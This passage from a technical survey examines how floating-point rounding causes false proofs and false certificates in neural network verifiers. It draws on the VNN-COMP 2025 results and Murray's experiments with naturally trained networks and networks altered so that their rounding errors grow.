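| PyRAT, GPU | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| NeuralSAT, either | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Marabou, processor | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| JET, either | 2 | 0 | 7 |

Every wrong answer was a false proof. JET and the sound version of PyRAT made no mistakes but rarely finished. NeuralSAT did best without outward rounding, although nine problems are too few to show that it is reliable.

The benchmark is also unusually sensitive to rounding. Each network encodes a logic puzzle whose variables must be 0 or 1, and a counterexample must keep the second output at or below zero. Any input other than 0 or 1 makes this output positive, so by continuity it is never negative and must be exactly 0 at every counterexample. As with the resting point of a controller, this leaves no margin for error, and the slightest error in the wrong direction can remove the only counterexamples. Tsao and Talbot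 attribute the false proofs to rounding, but they don't trace the individual errors to their source. With attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made no mistakes on this benchmark in the 2025 verification competition.

Their other evidence is that, on a set of equations with sines and cosines, three of Gurobi's six values fell outside intervals guaranteed to contain a solution. The largest miss was about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴, roughly 30 million times smaller than Gurobi's stated tolerance for constraint violations. This confirms that Gurobi's answers are approximate but doesn't suggest a serious error.

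### What the 2025 competition recorded

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine but not on another. The competition's organisers had not noticed this in earlier years.

To check a counterexample, the organisers ran its input through the network with a standard program and ignored the tool's recorded output. This gives every tool the same test, but it can reject a counterexample that was genuine on the tool's own hardware. The organisers therefore published two sets of results, one requiring the output to violate the property exactly and the other allowing it to fall short of a violation by up to 10⁻⁶.

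The choice had a large effect on the number of answers in the main track that counted as wrong or lacked a valid counterexample:

| Tool | No tolerance | Tolerance of 10⁻⁶ |
|---|---|---|
| SobolBox | 55 | 437 |
| NeuralSAT | 5 | 17 |
| CORA | 2 | 20 |
| NNV | 0 | 19 |
| PyRAT | 0 | 2 |

α,β-CROWN and nnenum, the other two tools, had none under either rule. SobolBox relies on sampling, and its developer describes its proofs as unsound, so its total says little about rounding.

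For every tool in the table, the number of accepted proofs fell by exactly as much as the number of wrong answers rose. CORA, for instance, lost 18 proofs and gained 18 errors. The tolerance therefore turned accepted proofs into errors. That doesn't make those proofs false, because an output that misses a violation by 10⁻⁷ may still satisfy the property. Equally, the stricter rule doesn't show that they were true. (The counts of correctly reported violations are the same under both rules, which is surprising if the tolerance admitted more counterexamples.)

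The 2026 rules, described earlier, removed this conflict. A counterexample that relies on the tolerance no longer counts against tools that proved the property. This is fairer to the tools, but both answers can now earn points on the same problem, so the score doesn't show which one is correct for the deployed network.

### When rounding is negligible

Lorenz and colleagues take the view in *FullCert* that rounding effects are negligible in practice, and they are not alone in this. For ordinary networks the best evidence supports them. Murray searched for false certificates from an earlier certifier that computes with exact fractions and comes with a formal proof of correctness, but assumes that the network doesn't round. On three naturally trained 32-bit networks, false certificates existed only at tiny radii:

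| Number format | Radii of the false certificates found |
|---|---|
| 16-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁴ to 9 × 10⁻³ |
| 32-bit | 4 × 10⁻⁸ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 64-bit | 10⁻¹⁶ to 5 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

Changing one pixel by a single brightness step moves an image by about 4 × 10⁻³, so the 32-bit and 64-bit cases don't matter in practice. The largest 16-bit radii are about twice that distance. At the standard radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, Murray's attack found no false certificates among the test images in 32-bit arithmetic. An attack can miss false certificates, but the error terms can be used to prove most of these certificates correct. On MNIST, 0.09% of the test images lose their certificate when rounding is included.

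Rounding errors are no longer negligible when someone else chooses the weights. Murray altered the same three networks so that their rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while their accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The older certifier still certified most of the MNIST images. The attack then refuted 24 of the certificates issued on MNIST (0.25%), 204 on FashionMNIST (2.5%) and 370 on CIFAR-10 (7.9%), all for ordinary test images at the standard radii. The new certifier rejected all of the false certificates, but only because it certified nothing on the altered networks.

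A margin is therefore large enough if it exceeds Lε by more than the two error terms. On naturally trained networks, most test images meet this condition easily in 64-bit arithmetic and usually meet it in 32-bit arithmetic. Inputs chosen to lie at the edge of what a verifier can certify don't meet it, and neither do properties that hold with equality.

Certifying a training run is more complicated because the bounds cover parameters as well as predictions. For a parameter near 1, storing the updated value in 32 bits can add an error of about 6 × 10⁻⁸. If every training example can change by 0.0001 and the step size is 0.1, the one-parameter model from the section on intervals gives a radius of 10⁻⁵ after one step, nearly 170 times the rounding error. Ignoring rounding seems reasonable in this case, and the looseness of the intervals adds further protection as training continues.

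If only one example in a batch of 10,000 can change by that amount, the radius is 10⁻⁹, about a sixtieth of the rounding error and well below Gurobi's default tolerance. The stored parameter may then lie outside its certified interval even if the data is unchanged. The prediction usually won't change, since such a small shift matters only when the margin is also tiny. But rounding happens at every step, and training can amplify early errors just as it amplifies changes to the data. Murray's error terms cover a single forward pass, so they don't bound the error that accumulates over a training run.
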